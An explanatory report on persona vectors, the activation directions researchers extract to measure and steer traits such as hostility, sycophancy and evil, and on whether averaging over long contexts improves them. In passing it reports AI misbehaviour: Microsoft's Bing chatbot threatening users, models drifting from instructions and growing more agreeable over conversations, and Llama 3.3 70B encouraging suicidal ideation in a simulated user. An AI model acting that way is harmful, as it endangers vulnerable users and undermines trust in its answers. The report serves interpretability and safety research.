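# Persona vectors and character traits that show over long contexts in language models

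## What is a persona vector?

A persona vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations that tracks a character trait, such as hostility, helpfulness or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Researchers compute it by averaging the model's activations over text that shows the trait and subtracting the average over text that lacks it. They can then use the vector to estimate how strongly an output shows the trait, or to push the model towards or away from the trait.

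It is debatable how much text those averages should cover. A speaker's hostility usually shows over several sentences and persists when the subject changes, though most of the individual words could also appear in a kind answer. A direction estimated over a long stretch of text or conversation might therefore capture a trait better than a feature whose value comes from the activation at one token. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow just because people need many sentences to notice a trait. A researcher with access to the model's activations might need fewer tokens, because the model could in principle represent the trait in its activation at every token.

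### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model's function as predicting which tokens are most likely to come next in a given sequence. To generate text, software draws one token from the model's probability distribution, adds it to the context, which is the text so far, and runs the model again on the longer context.

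A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, to produce a prediction. Each token has a list of numbers that moves up through the stack, and every layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. The running sum is called the residual stream, and an activation is its content at one layer for one token. In GPT-2-XL, which *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) used for its early experiments, an activation has 1,600 entries. Each layer's attention mechanism brings in information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the 200th token can reflect all 199 before it.

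A list of 1,600 numbers is also a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and some directions in that space may correspond to properties of the text. Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that the average activation is (4, 3) over hostile answers and (1, −1) over friendly ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, u = (0.6, 0.8). To find how far any activation lies along u, one takes the dot product, also called the projection. For a token with activation (4, 2):

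4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.0

Say the next two tokens have activations (3, −1) and (−1, 2). Each of them projects to 1.0. The three readings are then 4, 1 and 1, and a researcher who looked only at the first token would call the answer a good deal more hostile than one who looked at the third. The average of the three activations is (2, 1), which projects to 2.0, the same as the average of the three readings. (This always holds, because the projection is linear.)

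The projection leaves out any part of the activation at right angles to u. The activations (4, 2) and (0, 5) both project to 4.0, so two quite different internal states can give the same reading for hostility.

Steering uses the same direction to change the model's behaviour. Adding 2u, or (1.2, 1.6), to the activation (3, −1) gives (4.2, 0.6), which raises the projection from 1.0 to 3.0. The higher layers then compute their predictions from the altered activation, and if the direction is labelled correctly, the text becomes more hostile.

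Researchers also read activations with probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on labelled examples. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Google's Gemma 3 yes/no questions with the answer already filled in, took the activation at the "Yes" or "No" token, and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the answer was factual. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. People work out afterwards what each feature stands for. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, mention a feature for words beginning with "w" in the small model Pythia-70M, and a well-known one for the Golden Gate Bridge in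 Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which made the model write about the bridge when researchers turned it up. A standard SAE's features are single-token features, because it computes them from the activation at one token without using their values at earlier tokens.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All of these methods assume that a property such as hostility corresponds to a direction. This assumption is an instance of the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022 as the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The idea dates back at least to 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues studied the vectors a language model had learned for single words. They found that "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as though one direction stood for gender. This kind of arithmetic fails for many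 other analogies. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

Under the strong version of the hypothesis, every feature a network uses is linear, but on current evidence this is false. For example, language models place the days of the week and the months of the year on a circle, which a single direction can't represent. The weak version is only that some features are linear. Many findings support it, including directions for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, but it is nearly impossible to refute, and finding a linear feature in one model doesn't guarantee that other features or other models will work the same way. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, the layer, the exact feature and the dataset. *The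 Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses.

Whether a probe finds a feature can depend on how the researcher defines it. Nanda and colleagues trained probes on a small model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes for black against white stones were only 62–75% accurate, which suggested that the model did not represent the board linearly. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead distinguished "my stone" from "your stone". The same problem can arise with traits, and is probably worse, because "hostile" is less clearly defined than the colour of a stone. A weak result for a trait may mean only that the researcher's definition differs from the distinction the model makes.

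Park and colleagues distinguish three versions of the hypothesis, a division that fits persona vectors well: all contrasting pairs (such as a hostile and a friendly answer to the same question) differ along a shared direction, a linear probe can measure the property, and adding a vector can change it. They proved that the three versions coincide under a suitable choice of inner product, the rule for measuring angles and lengths in the space. But the proof applies only to the last layer, and researchers generally take persona vectors from the middle layers or somewhat later ones. There, a vector that steers the model well might still be a poor measure of the trait, so each ability needs its own evidence.

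### Persona and trait

The usual justification for describing a token-predicting network as having a character comes from Shanahan and colleagues. To turn a bare language model into a chat partner, a developer places a script before the conversation, consisting of a preamble that describes a helpful assistant and a few sample exchanges. The most plausible continuation of the script is whatever that assistant would say next, so the model in effect plays the part. Further training makes the part more polite and harder to dislodge, but the conversation keeps adding to the description of the character and can still overwrite it. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-4, threatened some users and professed love to others. Shanahan and colleagues read this as the model taking up stock roles that the conversation had cued.

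Shanahan and colleagues offer role play as a guard against anthropomorphism, since it lets one call the character hostile without ascribing hostility to the network. They note that the comparison with an actor fails because an actor studies one part beforehand, whereas the model keeps a distribution of possible characters and narrows it as the dialogue goes on. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, has it reveal the object and then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers. If character works the same way, the opening words of a reply leave several characters possible and later text rules some of them out, which would favour measuring character over longer stretches. Shanahan and colleagues say they take no position on whether the characters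 have any explicit representation inside the network. The persona-vector literature has to support by experiment the further claim that they do, and that they are represented as directions.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) later developed the role-play view. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, the long first phase of learning to predict text, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Directions for traits should therefore exist before the Assistant is trained, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found some in saved intermediate versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. An unfinished model does not follow instructions, so the researchers had it continue stories about a person named Alex who was, for example, out to cause harm.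 Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from such early versions still steered the finished chat model, although humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on third-person stories about human characters, and traits of those characters then appeared in the Assistant. Both results fit the idea that a model uses some of the same mechanisms for the people it writes about and for the character it speaks as.

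Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that the field has no precise definition of "persona" and that researchers use the word interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". They themselves write of an "Evil persona". It helps to distinguish personas from traits. A persona is the character that a model is currently speaking as, which may be the default Assistant. A trait is a lasting disposition of a persona. A persona has many traits, and several personas can share the same trait.

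*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because they respond consistently to each kind of situation. By this standard, a single rude sentence is weak evidence of lasting hostility, since it may be a quotation, a joke, or the reply almost anyone would have given.

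### From prompt pairs to persona vectors

The method grew out of steering. Researchers had already found that they could shift a generated image along a "smile" direction, and in 2022 Subramani and colleagues used numerical optimisation to search for vectors that would make a language model produce a chosen sentence. Turner and colleagues showed that a search was unnecessary. They ran the model on a pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the scaled difference to the model's activations while it processed new text. Given the words "I hate you because", the steered model wrote about how beautiful "you" are. With a wedding vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

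One pair of prompts gives a noisy estimate, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023, often cited as Rimsky and colleagues) averaged over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the answer letter for the behaviour they wanted and the other with the letter for its opposite. They read the activation only at that letter. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector did poorly on the same kind of test, where adding it lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60. In free-form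 answers, however, the vectors shifted all seven behaviours in the intended direction, according to GPT-4's ratings.

Panickssery and colleagues averaged over many questions but used only one token from each, and the directions they obtained still changed the tone and content of whole paragraphs. This result is evidence against any strong form of the argument for using long text.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason for using more tokens in some cases. It separates concepts, such as truth or happiness, from functions, which are things a model does, such as lying or following instructions. For a concept, Zou and colleagues asked the model how much of it a passage contained and by default read the activation at the last token of the question. For a function, they collected activations from every token of the response, reasoning that a model that is being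 honest has to be honest at each new token. A character trait resembles a function more than a concept. They fitted a direction to all the collected activations without averaging them over each response. A direction estimated from many tokens this way can still be read at a single token, and they plotted its projection token by token to show where in an answer the model was lying.

Chen, Arditi, Sleight, Evans and Lindsey introduced the term "persona vector" in 2025. Their method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language, has the model itself write responses with and without the trait, and subtracts the model's mean activations without the trait from those with it. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) restate the formula in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* and credit Chen and colleagues with formalising the earlier work on steering. The best-known examples are evil, sycophancy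 and hallucination (making up facts). Uses include monitoring how further training changes a model and filtering the training data. For the argument about long text, the most important step is averaging over all tokens of a response, called the response mean, instead of using the single answer letter.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applied similar methods to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and tracked the model's position turn by turn through whole conversations. The researchers again built the vectors by averaging over separate responses to single questions. Persona vectors built this way pool many tokens, but those tokens include nothing that takes more than one reply to develop.

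## Why might a trait need many tokens to measure?

The usual argument for measuring character over long text is that one token is a noisy sample of a trait, and averaging over many tokens reduces the noise. How much averaging helps depends on how much neighbouring tokens have in common and on what else stays the same throughout the text. It also depends on what people mean by "long context", because they use the phrase for three different claims.

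### Three meanings of "long context"

Needing many tokens to measure a trait can refer to how researchers compute its vector, by averaging activations over many tokens. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) averaged activations over the tokens of each response to find a direction for altruism in the open model Qwen 2.5-7B. This procedure doesn't require altruism to last, and it would work equally well for a mood that passed after one reply.

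"Long context" can also mean that the trait itself persists, so that a model that is hostile at the 50th token is still hostile at the 5,000th. This claim about the model can be false. *Model vs. User* (2026) tracked the values that models expressed from turn to turn. On a trade-off between self-direction and security, Qwen3-14B expressed its initial leaning strongly in the first turn and more mildly later, even when nobody steered it. Averaging over all the turns would give a value in between, which describes neither the start nor the end of the conversation.

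A trait may also need many tokens because it appears only after a lot of context has built up. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several findings of this kind. Li and colleagues found that models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and Jain and colleagues found that more interaction context can make a model more inclined to agree with the user. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, Llama 3.3 70B moved away from its default persona while talking to a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged suicidal ideation. One late reply would be more informative about that change than an average over the whole conversation, because the average includes the early turns in which nothing was wrong.

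How many tokens a trait takes to measure doesn't depend on how late in a conversation it appears. A trait can be present from the first word and still take hundreds of tokens to measure, while one that takes twenty turns to appear can then be obvious from a single token.

### Estimating a vector and reading it

Researchers can average over tokens when they estimate a direction from examples, when they measure it in new text, or both. Zou and colleagues pooled many tokens to estimate a direction but measured it one token at a time, whereas Lu and colleagues averaged at both stages.

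Papers differ in which tokens they use to compute steering and persona vectors. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) describe the difference in mean activations at the last prompt token as the de facto standard for steering vectors. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes three versions of each persona vector, from the mean over the prompt, the mean over the response and the last prompt token, and uses the response mean in its experiments.

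### A toy model

A simple model shows what averaging can achieve. Suppose that each token's projection onto a hostility direction is the sum of two terms:

projection = trait term + token noise

The trait term is 0.5 at every token of a hostile text and 0 at every token of a friendly one. The noise has a standard deviation of 2 and represents everything else that changes the projection from token to token, such as grammar or word meaning. These numbers are made up for illustration.

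In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) similarly assume that a speaker's choice of each token depends on both high-level variables, which stay roughly constant over a sequence, and local ones. In a sentence about photosynthesis, "scientific explanation" would apply throughout, while "plural noun" would apply only at words such as "plants".

With a single token, the two kinds of text differ by 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 standard deviations. If the noise is normally distributed and both kinds of text are equally common, the best guess from one token is right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

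Averaging over 200 tokens whose noise is independent leaves the trait term at 0.5 but reduces the standard deviation of the average to 2 / √200, or about 0.14. The texts now differ by about 3.5 standard deviations, and the best guess is right about 96% of the time.

The noise at neighbouring tokens is unlikely to be independent, though, because they usually belong to the same phrase and the same subject. Suppose that neighbours have a correlation of 0.9, and that the correlation between tokens k places apart is 0.9 to the power k, so that it falls to about 0.35 at ten places. The effective number of tokens is the number of independent tokens that would give an equally precise average. For a long text with n tokens and a correlation of ρ between neighbours, it is approximately:

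n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

For 200 tokens this gives 200 × 0.1 / 1.9, or about 10.5. (The exact sum gives about 11, because 200 tokens is not very long by this standard.) The separation is 0.25 × √10.5, or about 0.8 standard deviations, and the best guess is right about 66% of the time. Getting back to 3.5 standard deviations would take about 3,800 tokens. Correlation therefore makes each reply less informative, which is a stronger reason to read many replies, if the trait lasts that long.

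Real activations are correlated across tokens. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured the similarity between activations at different positions in five open models. In the shallowest layers, the similarity decayed within a few tokens. At any given distance it was larger in deeper layers, which matters because researchers usually take persona vectors from the middle layers or later. However, Cagnetta and Acevedo compared whole activations, not projections onto a trait direction, so their results don't provide a realistic value for ρ. Any single value would also be a simplification. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the correlation at a given distance changes with the position in the text.

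The toy model also assumes that the trait adds the same amount to every token. Suppose instead that a 200-token reply is polite apart from one insult, which raises the projection at its own token by 10. That token stands 5 standard deviations above the usual level, but the response mean rises by only 0.05, about a third of its own standard deviation even with independent noise. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes this dilution and considers two alternatives to the mean: the last token alone, and max pooling, which keeps the highest value of each signal across the tokens. In its tests, the last token did best for environmental content, and max pooling did best for social and governance content. In long texts, though, the highest value tends to be high by chance. Among 200 independent tokens with no trait, it would typically be about 5.5.

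### A single activation already draws on the context

Treating each token as an independent sample ignores the earlier context that attention brings into every activation. If the language model kept a running estimate of how hostile the speaker is and included it in every activation, researchers would not need to average over tokens themselves. In the toy model, the trait term at the last token would then be larger than 0.5. If it were 7, that token alone would separate hostile from friendly text as well as the mean of 200 independent tokens does.

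A single token position can be informative. *Many Are My Names* (2026) cites a finding by Sofroniew and colleagues that the activation just before the first token of a reply, when there is no response yet to average over, predicts the emotion the model then expresses. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the last token of a text separated the labelled classes better than max pooling did, for both concepts and all three models tested.

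*EPSVec* (2026) directly compares the last token with the mean, though its vectors describe a whole dataset and help a model generate synthetic text like it. On film reviews, vectors from the mean scored 72.3 on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles real text, while vectors from the last token scored 66.5. The last-token vectors were slightly ahead on classification accuracy, but under a stricter privacy setting the mean vectors scored higher on both measures. The last-token vectors still worked reasonably well.

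None of these tests measured a lasting character trait, and an activation doesn't necessarily contain everything it could. The model uses the activation at each position mainly to predict what follows, so activations at some positions, such as commas, may not encode the speaker's character. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* that the signals of individual features fade at very different rates.

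A result from Lubana and colleagues supports this objection in two ways. They found that the activations at the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. Some of that match would occur even without real dependence, because a weighted sum of 500 vectors can approximate part of almost any vector. But to the extent that the dependence is real, each activation already contains much of the information in earlier ones, so averaging them adds less new information than the token count suggests. If the model represents the speaker wrongly early on, later activations may also repeat the error, and averaging would not remove it.

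### Many prompts can replace many tokens

Averaging over separate prompts also reduces noise. In the toy model, one token from each of 200 unrelated prompts gives 200 independent samples, while 200 consecutive tokens from one reply are equivalent to only about 10.5. So for the same number of tokens, short samples from many sources estimate a direction much better than a long sample from one source. This would explain how Panickssery and colleagues could get working vectors from a single letter in each of hundreds of pairs.

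*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) similarly relies on variety. To find directions for the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits, the researchers averaged the activations of all characters with the same score on a trait, then fitted a line to the averages. They averaged to cancel out individual differences between the characters, and they found that this made the fitted directions more stable.

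Researchers can average across many responses and across the tokens within each one. Once a model has generated 200 responses, using every token takes little more computation than using one from each. If each response is equivalent to 10.5 independent tokens, this reduces the noise in the overall average by a further factor of about three. That is a good practical reason to use response means, but it doesn't show that the trait is undetectable at single tokens or that the researchers needed long conversations.

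Averaging over many prompts can estimate a model's general tendency, but it can't show whether a particular conversation has turned hostile. Having the model answer the latest message several times would average out chance differences in wording, but every answer would still depend on the same history. If one token is too noisy to measure the trait, the remaining option is to use more tokens from that conversation.

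### Averaging keeps everything else that lasts

The most serious problem for the statistical argument is that averaging over more tokens reduces only the noise that varies from token to token. A conversation's topic, language and format can last as long as its speaker's character, so they remain in the average too.

Suppose the topic shifts the hostility projection by a fixed amount throughout each text, and these shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5 across texts. With 200 independent tokens, the separation between hostile and friendly texts then falls from 3.5 standard deviations to just under 1. More tokens from the same text hardly help, because the separation can't exceed 1, which is the difference between the two means (0.5) divided by the standard deviation of the shifts (0.5). At that limit, the best guess about whether a text is hostile or friendly is right about 69% of the time.

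Cagnetta and Acevedo found a component like this in real models. In the deeper layers, the correlation between activations levelled off above zero as the distance between tokens grew, and this plateau extended across the whole text. The plateau remained when they shuffled the order of the tokens and disappeared when they subtracted each text's mean activation. A response mean is the same kind of average, so it contains whatever the tokens of the response share. They add that this shared component need not be an artefact, since it may encode information that stays relevant throughout the text. It would include a lasting trait but also the subject of the conversation, so persistence alone can't distinguish a trait such as hostility from a subject such as plant biology. Bhalla and colleagues similarly group meaning and intent together as high-level variables.

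Much of what an activation represents is unrelated to character. Lu and colleagues measured how much of the variation in activations lay along the main directions that distinguish their role-played characters. Across 18,777 Assistant responses from a chat dataset, the share was between 19.4% and 33.6%, depending on the model. They suggest that the rest probably concerns the content and syntax of the response.

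If topics vary at random between the hostile and friendly examples, researchers can cancel out their effect by using more examples to estimate the vector. More examples won't cancel out a property that varies with the trait. Response length could be one such property. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), models gave systematically longer responses with a persona than without one. A vector from such a contrast could partly measure length, and averaging over more tokens would only measure length more precisely.

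Kocielnik and colleagues found a confound of this kind in vectors for risk-taking. Some of their vectors came from instructions for a card game in which turning over more cards is riskier. Telling a model to turn over as many cards as possible tells it to take risks, but also to choose a large number. After the researchers removed the components of these vectors along surface cues such as quantity, the vectors kept only 32% of their effect on the models' behaviour. The researchers had read the activations at the last prompt token, so averaging over tokens didn't cause the confound, but it doesn't remove it either.

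It isn't always clear what counts as a confound. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* treats response length as a mediator, a step through which the persona has some of its effects, because the persona instruction makes the responses longer. Kocielnik and colleagues also acknowledge that their surface cues may be part of the intended policy. Removing every difference in length or wording may therefore also remove some of the trait.

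### A curt answer

If a user asks whether to rewrite a piece of code and a model replies, "No. Leave it," the same tokens can be efficient or hostile depending on the earlier conversation. The reply is efficient if the user is trying to repair a broken website and has asked for answers of a few words. It is hostile if the user has described a week of work and asked for advice, and the model has been belittling them for several turns.

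The activations at "No" may differ between the two conversations because the model has read different text before it. If the model represents the speaker's attitude at every token, a reading at "No" could distinguish the conversations. Otherwise, averaging the activations over the earlier replies might, since only one conversation contains belittling remarks.

Both methods can fail if the hostile examples used to estimate the vector were shorter than the friendly ones, because the vector would then partly measure brevity. If brevity adds 0.4 to the projection at every token of the efficient conversation, the shift at one token is 0.2 standard deviations, which is too small to support a conclusion. Averaged over 200 independent tokens, the same shift is 2.8 standard deviations of the average, and a researcher could confidently but wrongly call the efficient model hostile.

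A high overall score might not reveal that a trait direction partly tracks brevity. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a direction for impoliteness separated replies that a model had judged contemptuous from other replies with an AUROC of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper cautions that such pooled associations don't independently validate every interpretation of a trait direction. If a test set contained few short, friendly replies, a direction that partly tracked brevity could score very well. A better contrast would include long hostile answers and short friendly ones in equal numbers, so that brevity cancels in the subtraction. Reading more of the conversation would then make the estimate of hostility more precise without amplifying the effect of brevity.

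## How is a persona vector extracted?

Most researchers who extract persona vectors follow the procedure that Chen and colleagues published in 2025. Language models write the prompts and responses and then score the results, so the procedure needs no examples written by people. Some details that differ between papers, such as the choice of tokens, affect what the vector measures.

### The standard procedure

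The researcher first describes the trait. For example, *Persona Vectors in Games* described altruistic responses as ones that emphasise benefiting other people, often at some loss or risk to the speaker, without expecting anything in return. A language model then uses the description to write pairs of opposed system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation), usually five. In a pair that Lu and colleagues used for impoliteness, one prompt is an instruction to be "impolite or harsh" and the other is an instruction to remain polite and respectful.

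A small model can write these prompts. *PERSONA* (2026) extracted vectors for LLaMA-3-8B using prompts written by the much smaller Qwen2.5-1B. Steering with the vectors scored 8.93 on a personality benchmark, compared with 8.39 for telling the model which personality to adopt.

The negative prompt matters as much as the positive one because the vector is computed from the difference between them. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, responses under the selfish prompts had about the same altruism ratings and projections as responses under no prompt. The paper suggests that the model may be selfish by default, or that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one axis. Subtraction doesn't show which explanation is right, because it produces a single axis either way.

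The model then answers the same questions under both prompts, so that the topics cancel when the researcher subtracts. The questions should bring out the trait without asking for it. Lu and colleagues asked, for example, "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" *Persona Matters* used 20 questions and five pairs of prompts, which gives 100 responses on each side. *Persona Vectors in Games* used 50 moral dilemmas, which gives 250.

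A judge model, often GPT-4.1-mini, scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait, and in many papers for coherence too. *Persona Matters* kept only responses that scored at least 50 on both. This removes refusals and responses that ignore the prompt, but it can also upset the balance of topics. For example, if a model refuses to give hostile answers to medical questions, only friendly medical answers will remain. *Persona Vectors in Games* avoided this by keeping a pair of responses only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the selfish one scored below 50.

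Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked how far the result depends on the judge. Two people each agreed with GPT-4.1-mini in 91% of comparisons, although every comparison set a response that the judge had scored above 70 against one it had scored below 20, which is an easy test. The researchers also repeated the extraction with a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two versions of each vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions of length one, so it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

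Next, the researcher runs the model over each remaining response and computes the response mean. *SYNC* (2026) gives the usual reason for averaging, that a whole response carries a persona and no single token does. This is an assumption of the method, not an experimental result. *SYNC* adds that two responses to the same prompt then differ only in how they express the persona, but they can also differ in length or in how much they explain.

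The last calculation is the subtraction. Let h̄(r) be the response mean of response r at some layer, P the set of responses that show the trait, and N the set of responses that don't. The persona vector at that layer is:

v = (1/|P|) × Σ h̄(r) for r in P − (1/|N|) × Σ h̄(r) for r in N

Here |P| and |N| are the numbers of responses in the two sets.

This gives one vector per layer, and the researcher usually picks one of them. *Persona Matters* took a layer near the middle of each model because earlier work had found middle layers best for steering. *Persona Vectors in Games* used layer 20 of 28, where steering had stable and interpretable effects. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) instead learned a weight for each layer, giving more weight to layers that separated high from low levels of a trait. The layer where steering works best might not be the best one for measuring the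 trait.

### A small example

Suppose a model with two-dimensional activations gives three responses under a hostile prompt and two under a friendly one. The judge scores each response for hostility.

| Response | Prompt | Judge's score | Activations at each token | Response mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | hostile | 90 | (6, 3), (4, 5) | (5, 4) |
| B | hostile | 80 | (2, 1), (4, 3), (3, 0), (3, 4) | (3, 2) |
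| C | hostile | 10 | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| D | friendly | 0 | (3, 1), (1, −1) | (2, 0) |
| E | friendly | 5 | (0, −3), (0, −1) | (0, −2) |

Response C fails the filter, perhaps because the model refused to be rude. A and B average (4, 3), and D and E average (1, −1). These are the same averages as in the report's first example, so v is again (3, 4), with length 5.

If the researcher had kept C, the hostile average would have been (3, 2) and the vector (2, 3), with a length of about 3.6. The vector would have pointed in almost the same direction but been more than a quarter shorter. Its length matters when researchers steer with the raw difference, as in *Persona Matters*. Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoided the problem by dividing each vector by its length before steering.

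The procedure also gives every response equal weight, regardless of length. Response B has twice as many tokens as A, so each token of B counts half as much. Pooling all six tokens of A and B would have given (3.7, 2.7) instead of (4, 3). Equal weighting stops a few long responses from dominating the vector, but it gives each token in a short response more influence.

### What the system prompt adds

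Attention lets every response token draw on the system prompt, so part of a persona vector may represent the instruction to be hostile rather than hostility itself. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, investigated this for ten basic human values, such as benevolence, power and tradition. They collected 26,334 real user queries and had models answer them twice, once with an empty system prompt and once with a prompt to prioritise one value. GPT-4o-mini sorted each set of responses into those that expressed the value and those that didn't, and the researchers took the difference between the two groups' response means within each set.

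The prompted and unprompted vectors overlapped, and both changed the values the models expressed. However, the part unique to the prompted vectors made the models follow instructions more closely, even in unrelated tasks such as translation.

This effect is probably weaker in the standard procedure. Han and colleagues' prompted vectors come from comparing responses that followed the prompt with responses that didn't. In the standard procedure, the model follows an instruction on both sides of the comparison, so much of the compliance should cancel. Some may remain for a trait such as evil, because a model trained to be harmless has to depart further from its usual behaviour to obey the evil prompt than the kind one. Sorting unprompted responses avoids the problem, but works only if the model sometimes shows the trait without being told to.

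### Which tokens to average

The response mean is one of four common choices. Another is the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its reply. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) used only this position. This saves compute because the model doesn't have to generate a response, but it measures what the model is about to do, not what it does. Chat models also wrap the user's text in special tokens that mark where each turn starts and ends. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that the number of these tokens varies between models, which can change the best position to read.

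Another option is to average activations over all the input tokens. Malik and ElSherief (2026) did this in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, using maths problems with and without a persona instruction. Only one set of prompts contains the instruction, so that set's average reflects the instruction's wording as well as any effect it has on the model.

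The fourth choice is the last token of a text that the model reads but did not write. For each of the Big Five personality traits, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, used 200 matched pairs of sentences, one high in the trait and one low, and took the difference between their activations at the last token. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* also used the last token, with 5,000 high and 5,000 low examples per trait. Matched sentences let the researcher control length and topic, which the standard procedure leaves to the model. But the last token of a sentence is often a full stop, and the sentences may not express the trait the way the model would.

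Few studies compare these choices directly. In the closest test of the response mean, Han and colleagues compared it with vectors extracted from five tokens at the beginning, middle or end of each response. All three versions steered more weakly than the mean over the whole response.

Noise is unlikely to be the main reason, because so many responses are averaged. The tokens in different parts of a response probably carry different aspects of a value, and the mean includes all of them. This supports using the whole response, but only tentatively, because how strongly a vector steers depends on its length as well as its direction, and a value such as tradition is not quite a character trait.

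Two other comparisons favoured the mean, though for properties less closely related to character. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that vectors for a target language worked better when averaged over all tokens than when taken from the last token, which the paper describes as sensitive to punctuation and position. Language is an easy case for averaging because it shows in nearly every word of a text, whereas hostility shows in only a few. Malik and ElSherief found that averaging over the whole prompt gave more control than using the last token or the instruction alone. Two of their six personas were frustration and refusal, but the others included using emoji, writing in capitals and replying in Chinese.

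There seems to be no published comparison of all four choices for a character trait on the same model and test. Existing results suggest that a mean is the safer default for steering, but they don't establish that it measures a trait better. A mean also isn't necessary, since vectors from last tokens can work too.

None of these methods averages over more than one response. Han and colleagues used only the first query of each conversation. Moskvoretskii and colleagues stopped every response at 64 tokens, and their vectors still changed the models' behaviour, so a usable vector doesn't require long text. In the standard procedure, a system prompt imposes the trait from the first word, so the examples can't show whether the trait would persist after a change of subject without that prompt.

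### From single traits to a space of roles

In January 2026, Lu and colleagues extended the procedure from a few traits to their 275 roles in three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, the model answered the same 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 responses. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the model was fully playing the role, partly playing it while still identifying as an AI, or not playing it at all. The researchers computed separate vectors for full and partial role play whenever at least ten responses fell into that category, which produced between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

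A role such as consultant has no obvious opposite, so Lu and colleagues didn't use opposed prompts. They took the mean activation over each role's responses as its vector, then subtracted the average of all the role vectors from each one. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Four components accounted for 70% of the variance between role vectors in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These are few components for hundreds of vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions, but they describe differences between averages, and single responses vary in many more ways.

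The first component was similar in all three models. It ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 between any two models. Later components were less similar, and Gemma's third had almost nothing in common with the third in Qwen or Llama.

Lu and colleagues also collected 1,200 responses from each model in its default persona, using either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". On a scale where 0 and 1 are the most extreme roles, the default Assistant was 0.03 from one end of the first component and at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine.

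This led them to define the Assistant Axis as a difference of means:

Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default Assistant − mean of all fully role-played role vectors

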